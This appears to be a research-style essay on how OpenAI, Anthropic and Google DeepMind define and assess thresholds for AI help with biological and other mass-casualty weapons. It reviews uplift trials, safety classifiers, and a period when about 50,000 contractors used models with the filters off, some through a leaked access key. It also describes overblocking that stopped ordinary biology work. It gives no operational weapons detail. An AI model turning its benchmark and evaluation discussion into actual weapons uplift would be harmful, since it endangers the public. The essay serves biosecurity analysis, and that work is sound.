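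The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The risks it covers include CBRN attacks and accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging, but it sets no casualty figure for them. Developers who sign must define their own measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

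Both sets of rules therefore rely on thresholds that the companies write. Anterola and colleagues note that California can penalise developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, but not for missing a shared standard. They report that New York's RAISE Act also sets the line at 50 people or $1 billion.

Anthropic does not use SB 53's definition in its main policy and handles legal requirements in separate documents, while OpenAI (2026) published a single document for both California and the EU, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28. Its two upper tiers for CBRN repeat OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical. The lowest tier covers models that add little to public information or give experts minor help. An example of the middle tier is information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" that a non-specialist would struggle to find elsewhere. This comes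 close to what the Virology Capabilities Test measures, but OpenAI's definition also requires that the help enable a novice to create a threat.

### Why no definition names a score

Test scores influence these decisions, although they aren't part of the definitions. OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, such as 80% on the questions it developed with Gryphon Scientific, as signs that a model may have reached a level. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the scores with other evidence, which can include expert testing and laboratory studies, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. OpenAI says some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that it has. The company has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

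In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It had found that predefined tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Since then, its staff have had to argue that a model is far enough below the threshold. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify which tests will determine this.

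A fixed score would have worked badly as a threshold. If the threshold had been the median virologist's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have crossed it in February 2024, more than a year before Anthropic became the first of the three companies to act as if a model had reached its known-threat threshold. If it had been 80% on the Gryphon questions, whether GPT-Rosalind-6 crossed it would have depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Developers could also train a model to do well or badly on a known test.

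A threshold that relies on judgement is hard for outsiders to check. A company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding the evidence reassuring, and if the definition contains no number, neither a regulator nor a competitor can show that the company judged wrongly.

### Could companies share one threshold?

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum, which any company could exceed but none could fall below. They calculate the risk from each type of attack as:

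risk = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

An attacker has to complete several stages, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing a stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. If an attacker can try two routes through a stage, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of completing it rises to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Treating such a stage as a single route would understate the risk.

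For cyberattacks, the researchers proposed a simple trigger based on a simulated company network that evaluators have built. A model would cross the threshold if it completed all 32 steps of an attack on the network within a set token budget, even once. They found no equivalent for biology. The Gryphon questions are saturated, so they no longer distinguish between models. The Virology Capabilities Test still does, but it covers only part of the process behind a biological attack. Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering all of it, but other groups cannot repeat them independently. Sophisticated biological attacks have also been too rare to provide a record for checking estimates.

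The paper therefore only describes what a biological threshold might look like. Specialists would estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chances at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulated scenarios. A model might cross the threshold if it at least doubled the overall chance of success in a tenth or more of the scenarios. But the improvement would have to come mainly at the stages that depend on physical access or tacit knowledge. Anterola and colleagues reason that models have already removed most of the difficulty of finding information, so making it even easier to find would hardly change the result.

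This restriction fits poorly with their own formula. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are three stages, one that depends on information and two on practical skill, and that the chances of completing them are 80%, 5% and 5%. The overall chance is 0.2%, and perfect information would raise it only to 0.25%, which supports their argument. But their baseline is the period before generative AI, when the chance at the information stage might have been 20% and the overall chance therefore 0.05%. Models would already have quadrupled the overall chance without improving anyone's practical skill, and a rule that counts mainly practical gains would miss most of that increase. The overall chance is tiny in both cases, but a threshold based on ratios should count a fourfold rise wherever it comes from.

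The proposed threshold would also apply later than the law does. Anterola and colleagues aim it at mass-casualty attacks, as the companies' own definitions do, and acknowledge that SB 53 covers far smaller attacks. They see the threshold and the law as complementary.

Their most useful finding is that all three companies' lower thresholds already describe roughly the same danger, but the companies still lack a way to measure it. That measurement may take years. Meanwhile, the companies could make their definitions more comparable by agreeing on the novice's training, the time allowed, the comparison year and the minimum harm, none of which requires a new test.

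## When did models reach the threshold for help with known weapons?

Leading models probably reached the threshold for help with known weapons between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but the developers' assessments don't establish a single date. OpenAI warned in February 2025 that its models were close to it. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent in July, because neither company could show that its model was below the threshold. Anthropic did not conclude that a model had probably crossed the threshold until 2026.

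### o1-preview and the missing evidence about novices

OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for weapons risk. In September 2024 it rated o1-preview Medium. It said the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat but could not replace the laboratory skills that non-experts lack, and it gave the same reasons for the full o1 in December. The claim about non-experts mattered more in practice, because a High rating would have delayed the release until added safeguards brought the risk back down.

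The evidence that o1-preview helped experts was fairly strong. OpenAI asked 44 biologists to compare the model's long answers with answers from other experts, who had used the internet. OpenAI drew each human answer from the experts' three best. The biologists judged o1-preview's answer more accurate 72% of the time and easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time. GPT-4o's figures were 52% and 54%. Six experts also used o1-preview for a week, and all found that it helped them significantly beyond what the internet offered, although it often invented citations and struggled with very long protocols.

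OpenAI had much less evidence about novices. It was still developing a practical test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it used multiple-choice questions as an early indication. Critics soon objected that a written test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. None of OpenAI's tests met both conditions.

On ProtocolQA, the questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, while experts with web access had scored about 79%. On the questions about tacit knowledge that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, o1-preview scored 69%, but OpenAI published no expert score. The model clearly failed a set of 33 questions about DNA cloning, scoring 39% against the experts' 60%, but the experts had specialised software that the model lacked. The cloning questions also come from the work of professional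 researchers, so a model could fail them and still coach a beginner.

OpenAI published expert scores for the Gryphon questions five months later. A PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile got 63% right. By that standard, o1-preview had beaten most experts, and so had GPT-4o, which scored 67% and was rated Low. The critics were right that the tests didn't settle the matter. OpenAI may still have been right about o1-preview, because a beginner doesn't learn sterile technique from a correct answer to a troubleshooting question. But it was relying more on that general argument than on its test results.

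### The warnings of February 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, using an early version of o3. OpenAI kept the rating at Medium but warned that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected models to cross the High threshold in the near future and called for better physical security for dangerous materials, since information would soon be a much smaller obstacle.

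The test results were mixed. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, deep research scored 62%, 21 points more than GPT-4o, and the average human score was 40%. (Experts average about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it is marked more strictly than the SecureBio questions, which required choosing only one answer.) On a version of ProtocolQA without answer options, deep research scored at most 28%, while 19 PhD scientists had a median score of 42%.

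A group of outside experts saw the results, tried the tool briefly and concluded that it would not "fully" enable the average novice. This was limited reassurance, because a model can help many people without fully enabling the average novice.

OpenAI also tested the deep research model on nuclear and radiological weapons, without the classified information a full test would need. The model scored 74% on 87 questions that required expert or tacit knowledge. OpenAI nonetheless believed the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop such weapons, and pointed out that governments tightly control the materials and facilities.

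Anthropic gave a similar warning that month when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept the model under its ordinary safeguards but said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter ones.

### o3 stays below High

In April 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 did not reach the High threshold, though OpenAI repeated its warning that models were on the cusp. The same month, SecureBio published its finding that o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. That finding doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's decision, because outscoring humans on virology questions was weak evidence of danger. In OpenAI's own tests, every model beat the average human score on such questions, including GPT-4o, which was rated Low.

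o3 fell clearly short only when OpenAI compared it with the consensus of a group of experts. The consensus score was 54% on the open-ended protocol questions and 80% on the Gryphon questions, and no version of o3 reached either. Against individuals it did better. One version with web access and no refusal training scored 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median scientist, although OpenAI later lowered this result after removing answers that the model might have found online.

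A group's consensus is a demanding standard for a threshold about novices, who would gain a lot from even one competent adviser. Although o3 fell short of that standard, the result did not show that the model was safe for novices to use.

### Claude Opus 4 and "no longer comfortable ruling out"

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 all its models were at ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3 adds better protection against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, smaller AI models that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous content. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because, it later said, it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for those safeguards. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

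A trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon shows why Anthropic separated the two models. The control group, which had only the internet, scored 25% on average. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at 2.8 times that score, or 70%.

| Group | Score | Range | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 31–53% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 50–76% | 2.53 |
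| Threshold | 70% | – | 2.8 |

Both models scored below the threshold. Sonnet 4's whole range was below it, but Opus 4's was not, and its true figure could plausibly have been above 70%. The real uncertainty was larger, because these ranges ignore any error in the control group's score. However, every plan written with Opus 4 contained mistakes that would have made it fail. After three days of testing, biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte saw substantially more risk at some stages of the process, but also errors that would stop many attackers.

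In February 2026 Anthropic was still significantly uncertain about the risk from Opus 4 and the stronger models that followed. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, and experts disagreed about how much tacit knowledge mattered. Its tests also used harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks and lasted days, while a real project would take months.

### ChatGPT agent and the burden of proof

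ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined deep research's ability to study many sources with the ability to operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI decided to treat it as High, while acknowledging in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its reason was that each recent model had been only slightly better than the one before, and these small improvements could add up to a model that crossed the threshold.

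This reasoning solves a problem with judging each release against the previous one. If a company accepts any model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last, it can go from a harmless model to a very dangerous one without finding a reason to stop.

OpenAI's standard tests had barely moved since February, even though the ruling had changed.

| | Deep research (February) | o3 (April) | ChatGPT agent (July) |
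|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (human average 40%) | 62% | Above 40% | No higher than earlier models |
| Open-ended protocol questions (median expert 42%, consensus 54%) | 28% | Up to 43%, later lowered | Best so far, but below 42% |
| Gryphon questions (80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80%) | 72% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |
| Ruling | Medium | Below High | Treated as High |

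ChatGPT agent improved on o3 mainly in work that required combining many sources. SecureBio chose ten questions from World-Class Biology, its test of rare expertise, that depended on thorough literature searches and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Where searching didn't help, it did about as well as o3. SecureBio's virologists also noticed that it could handle a long, multi-part request, from background reading to practical advice, in one conversation.

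OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts use a version without refusal training for three to five hours each. They thought it would substantially help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience, but that an undergraduate would still lack practical skill and judgement. The model also gave wrong details that could make a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts were most concerned about a resourceful novice who persisted despite these problems.

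None of this proves that the agent had crossed the High threshold, and OpenAI did not claim that it had. The main change since April was in the burden of proof. OpenAI had looked for evidence that o3 had reached the threshold, but with ChatGPT agent it looked for evidence that the model was still below it. It didn't find enough evidence in either case.

A simple calculation shows why a company might act before it is convinced. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, L the expected loss from releasing such a model without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, they are worthwhile when:

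p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

Suppose the loss from omitting safeguards on a model that has crossed the threshold would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards. The company should then add them once the probability that its model has crossed exceeds 5%, but it would want that probability to be well above 50% before announcing that the model had crossed. At 30%, it could add the safeguards and still believe that the model had probably not crossed. News reports that a model "reached" the threshold in mid-2025 therefore overstate what the companies found.

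Google DeepMind took a similar position in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that uses much more computation on each question. The company's policy includes an "early warning" level below the threshold, so that it can respond in time. The company reported that Deep Think's knowledge of some weapons scenarios was enough to set off this warning, and it added safeguards while it investigated whether the model had reached the actual threshold.

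In June 2026, gentic.news argued that gaps in measurement bias verdicts towards "not crossed", which is predictable when the burden of proof is on showing danger. It proposed intermediate warning levels to counter this. Its example was Anthropic's novel-threat threshold, but OpenAI's rulings on o1-preview and o3 also fit, because nobody had run the experiment that could have shown a novice succeeding with either model.

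Precaution gives companies less reason to find out whether a model has actually reached the threshold. After Opus 4, Anthropic required ASL-3 for any model with similar or greater general ability. By February 2026 it was reserving its expensive trials with people for weaker models, where the result could still change whether ASL-3 was required. That was a sensible use of money, but it left less direct evidence about the models that posed the most risk.

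### The firmer findings of 2026

Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic considered CB-1, its current threshold for known threats, "likely crossed". The model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time, and was good at combining knowledge from different fields. gentic.news reported that Anthropic also judged that the next model, Mythos 5, met CB-1.

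However, saving experts time is an odd reason for a finding about novices. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium in 2024 because it could help experts. A model that saves a virologist weeks of work may well help a biology graduate too, but the graduate might be unable to use what the virologist finds valuable. The finding is more convincing as a judgement about how far models had come since Opus 4, which Anthropic had already been unable to place below the threshold.

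Anthropic's wording has also varied. In August 2026, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that in the company's assessments Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities that the person could not find anywhere else. Anthropic published its August risk report one week later. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote there that it was still acting as though its models had crossed the known-weapons threshold, which is closer to describing a precaution than to reporting a finding.

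The overall risk can also be low after a model crosses the threshold, if safeguards hold or few people attempt an attack. Anthropic called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" in February 2026 and low in August.

### What forecasters expected

Outside experts expected this to take much longer. Around the start of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Most of the specialists thought a model would match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test only after 2030. Later testing suggested that o3 had done so in April 2025.

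The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models matched the team. The specialists thought that safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring it back down to about 0.4%. These are opinions about a very rare kind of event, and past epidemics cannot test them closely. But if the specialists held to these estimates, they should have become considerably more worried within a few months of answering.

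The developers' forecasts were much closer. In February 2025 OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold soon, and five months later it treated one as High. Anthropic thought its next model might need ASL-3, and three months later it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. The developers had the advantage of seeing unreleased models. They were also predicting their own decisions, which makes their success less impressive, since a company could make its forecast come true by being cautious. The specialists had to predict a test score, which a company's caution could not affect.

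### Classifiers, vetted users and blocked biologists

The rulings mattered mainly because they triggered safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI screened every conversation with an automated system that had two steps. A fast classifier picked out anything related to biology, and a reasoning model then classified whether that content was too dangerous to show. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 84% of the content it was meant to catch, but about a third of what it flagged was outside the dangerous categories. Ordinary traffic is easier to judge, but the result shows how hard it is to separate weapons work from research.

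OpenAI believed that an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice a suspicious pattern and ban the account. It said it might notify the police in extreme cases. It also planned a trusted access programme that would give vetted organisations working on biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers on dual-use topics, but still no help with weapons.

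Anthropic exempts some customers from its classifiers after checking them manually. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred other people were exempt. At large organisations, Anthropic had begun exempting named employees who needed it instead of everyone. Americans with the necessary security clearance can also use Claude without classifiers on classified government networks.

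These measures became much more disruptive with Fable 5. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, and conceded at the time that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It preferred this to delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months. When a classifier detected a biological question, the system passed it to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests sometimes stopped a session halfway through a task, and that the blocking became a running joke among users.

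In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from and retrained it, which reduced these switches by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results to patients and help doctors with clinical questions. The change was smaller than it sounds, because most of the newly permitted questions were about everyday health or education. Anthropic still blocked dual-use subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use the model for much of their work. They were waiting for Anthropic's own trusted access programme.

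Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Associated Press (2026) reported that the cases included attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic said it had blocked all the malicious activity it identified.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's biological safeguards also had a large gap. Until April 2026, the classifiers it first deployed with Opus 4 in May 2025 did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the fairly unskilled attackers that CB-1 is about.

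The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging that would have flagged dangerous conversations for a reviewer, so Anthropic could see no sign of a problem in its usual records.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors testing the model with dangerous questions. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the contractors. They found a handful of conversations about dual-use topics but no clearly concerning misuse.

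This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the worst conversations, because people read very few that it had not flagged. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more worried that similar gaps might exist. Its February 2026 risk report had not considered the contractor platforms, and Anthropic retrospectively raised that report's risk rating from very low to low.

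In a separate failure, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to a stronger model, Mythos Preview, without biological classifiers. Anthropic believed this model had probably crossed CB-1. It learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut it off within 90 minutes. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody was likely to have used the key for biological weapons, but he was troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many conversations they affect. The ruling on Opus 4 was based on the assumption that classifiers would stand between a capable model and its users, but for almost a year about 50,000 users had access without them.

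## Do expert-level answers help a novice in practice?

Models clearly help novices answer questions and write plans, but there is much less evidence that they help novices succeed in a laboratory. In one trial, novices answering hard biology questions were more than three times as accurate with models from 2025 as with the internet alone. In an eight-week laboratory trial with models of the same generation, 4 of 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without. A lack of practical skill explains some of the difference between the two trials, and bad advice from the models also seems to have contributed. Newer models no longer make some of those mistakes.

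### How an uplift trial works

To measure uplift, researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, often people with little training in biology, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use only the internet, and the other group can also use a model. Both groups attempt the same task, and experts grade the results, ideally without knowing who had a model.

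Keeping the control group free of AI has become hard because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Researchers have to block these summaries or ask participants to avoid them. Any summaries the control group still reads make the model being tested look less useful than it is.

Researchers usually report uplift as a ratio, but they don't all compare the same quantities. Anthropic compares average marks. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, the average mark for plans written with the model was 2.5 times the average for plans written without it, but every plan written with the model would have failed. The ratio therefore does not mean that 2.5 times as many people could have acquired a biological weapon.

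Laboratory researchers can divide success rates, which is closer to what matters for security. Others report an odds ratio. If a share p₁ of people succeed with a model and a share p₀ succeed without one:

ratio of success rates = p₁ / p₀

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of people with models and 55.3% of those without kept human cells growing, so people with models succeeded about 1.25 times as often. The odds ratio is about 1.8, and mistaking it for the ratio of success rates would greatly exaggerate how much the models helped.

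The control group's score also limits the ratio. If the control group scores 25%, the ratio can't exceed 4, even if the group using the model scores 100%. If the control group scores 60%, the limit is 1.7. When the control score is low, a small error in it changes the ratio considerably. If the control group in the Opus 4 trial had averaged 20% or 30% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 3.2 or 2.1, which are on either side of Anthropic's threshold for concern, 2.8.

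### The baseline before reasoning models

OpenAI published an early trial of this kind in January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Each person answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. If the gains were real, the experts benefited more than the students, which is the opposite of what security specialists fear. Refusals may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI gave only the experts a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions.

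*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from the research organisation RAND, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without models from the summer of 2023. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), although with so few teams the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Together, the two trials suggest that models of GPT-4's generation gave planners a small advantage at most.

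### Anthropic's two kinds of trial

Anthropic has used two tasks, and their scores are not comparable. In the weapons-acquisition trial, people drafted a plan for the whole process of obtaining a weapon. The virology-protocol trial covers detailed laboratory instructions.

The acquisition trial of Opus 4 was small, with 8 to 10 people in each group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms. They had up to two days, and the model had no safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. In a group of nine, one person scoring 90% instead of 45% raises the average by 5 points, so the result depended heavily on who happened to be in each group. The Institute looked at seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

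Anthropic later added the virology trial, first listing it among its tests for ASL-4, the safety level above the one it had applied to Opus 4. By April 2026 it was using such a trial to assess Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports that people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, and people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Average scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% for an agentic version of Mythos Preview, which can carry out many steps by itself.

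If one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, this improvement matters more than the averages suggest. Assuming failures occur independently, someone who averages 6.6 failures would write a protocol with none about 0.14% of the time (e^−6.6), and someone who averages 4.3 would do so about 1.4% of the time (e^−4.3). Cutting failures by a third would produce about ten times as many sound protocols, though nearly all protocols would still fail. In practice, some people make many mistakes and others few, so the true shares are probably higher and the difference between them smaller.

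### A one-hour quiz with safeguards on

In July 2025, OpenAI tested novices on ChatGPT agent in nearly the form that customers would get, with its refusals and filters working. A contractor recruited people with technical backgrounds outside biology, who first spent at least a day getting used to the agent. Each person then took two one-hour quizzes of 10 to 15 long-answer questions, each on creating a different biological threat. They had search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other.

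| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threat | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Second threat | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person to about the 73rd percentile of the control group. It tested whether the true effect was larger than this and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values so close to 1 are evidence against a large effect, not just a failure to detect one. A moderate effect is still possible. If we treat the two groups as separate samples, the first difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from −3 to +15.

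The result also reflects the product with its safeguards rather than what the underlying model knows. If the safeguards blocked the most useful answers, scores should have stayed about the same. OpenAI wanted that outcome, and it cited the study as evidence that people could not piece together dangerous information from many harmless-looking questions.

### Novices at the computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people much more time and several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took written tests over two months, alternating between answering questions with models and without them. Another 47 people, all of whom could program, did longer computing tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours allowed for the hardest.

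Across all the tests, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
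| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular biology | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, but the time limits favored the novices, who had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Comparing them with novices who lacked models is fairer, and the gain over that group is too large to be an artifact of the study's design.

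On most tests, the best model did better alone than with a novice. Novices checked the model's answers, compared different models and sometimes settled on a worse answer. Those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, so a novice could gain more from the same models by trusting them more, at least on written questions.

Models made no clear difference on one long virology problem, for which everyone had received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models helped on other tasks mainly by finding the right information, which the paper made unnecessary here. The comparison is flawed, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

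The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35%.

### Comparing all four kinds of weapon

Most trials have covered only biology, but Gupta and colleagues, who include staff at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a planning trial with 527 participants that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most participants had taken an introductory course in the relevant field. Some planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Others worked only with it or only without it. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

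Specialists graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether a model had helped. Gupta and colleagues called the uplift "material" only if some measure of quality improved by a statistically significant amount, equal to at least 10% of its scale, for both creating and revising plans. The specialists also judged whether the model's instruction was as good as a subject expert's.

| Field | Instruction at expert level or above | Material uplift |
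|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemistry result shows most clearly that an expert-level answer does not always provide uplift. The model's instruction was as good in chemistry as in the radiological field, but the technical quality of people's plans did not improve. One possible reason is that the control group could find equally useful chemistry information online. The model did help people with the practical, non-scientific side of existing chemical plans, but not enough to count as material uplift.

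A finding of "no material uplift" does not rule out some uplift. With only about 45 people per group in each field, and two significant improvements required at once, the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The nuclear scenario was also limited to obtaining and smuggling material and did not test building a weapon. After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat of the test.

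### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory studies had been brief or had involved ten people or fewer. The trial by Hong and colleagues at the non-profit Active Site had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no laboratory instruction. The researchers told them the goal of each task and left them to work out the procedure and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models had no safety classifiers.

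The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main question was how many people would complete the middle three.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
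| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. The last row comes from a statistical model that the researchers added after the trial to combine the evidence from all the tasks. Under this model, there is an 85.5% probability that language models help at least somewhat with a typical task of this kind, and an improvement of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely.

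Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, while the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result is good evidence against a very large effect but not against a doubling.

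Partial progress suggests a modest benefit. People with models learned to grow cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA.

The participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, people with models found them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

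### When the model gives the wrong answer

The DNA task shows where some participants went wrong. They first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, a computer task that requires no manual skill. By Hong and colleagues' count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested any materials chose correctly. Only 12 went on to make the right product, so the bench work seemed to be the obstacle.

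Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND. Many of the 56 participants had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, which they then used in the laboratory. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used an unsuitable method. This left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

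The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But the correction weakens the argument that manual skill was the main obstacle. In many cases, a model gave bad advice and the novice did not notice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

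Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but better advice on one step does not guarantee that more people will finish the whole task.

### Why plans improve more than laboratory results

Participants in a planning trial submit written plans, so a novice can copy in a model's answer and get marks for it without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice, and some of the necessary skills are easier to show than to describe, which may be why YouTube was so popular.

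Grading widens the gap because experts usually give partial credit for a plan, while an experiment either works or doesn't. Suppose a job has ten independent steps, and a novice gets each one right 30% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a model. The average mark on a written plan would rise from 30% to 70%, but the chance of getting all ten steps right would rise from almost zero to only 2.8% (0.7¹⁰). In a trial with 77 people in each group, we would expect about two successes with the model and none without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

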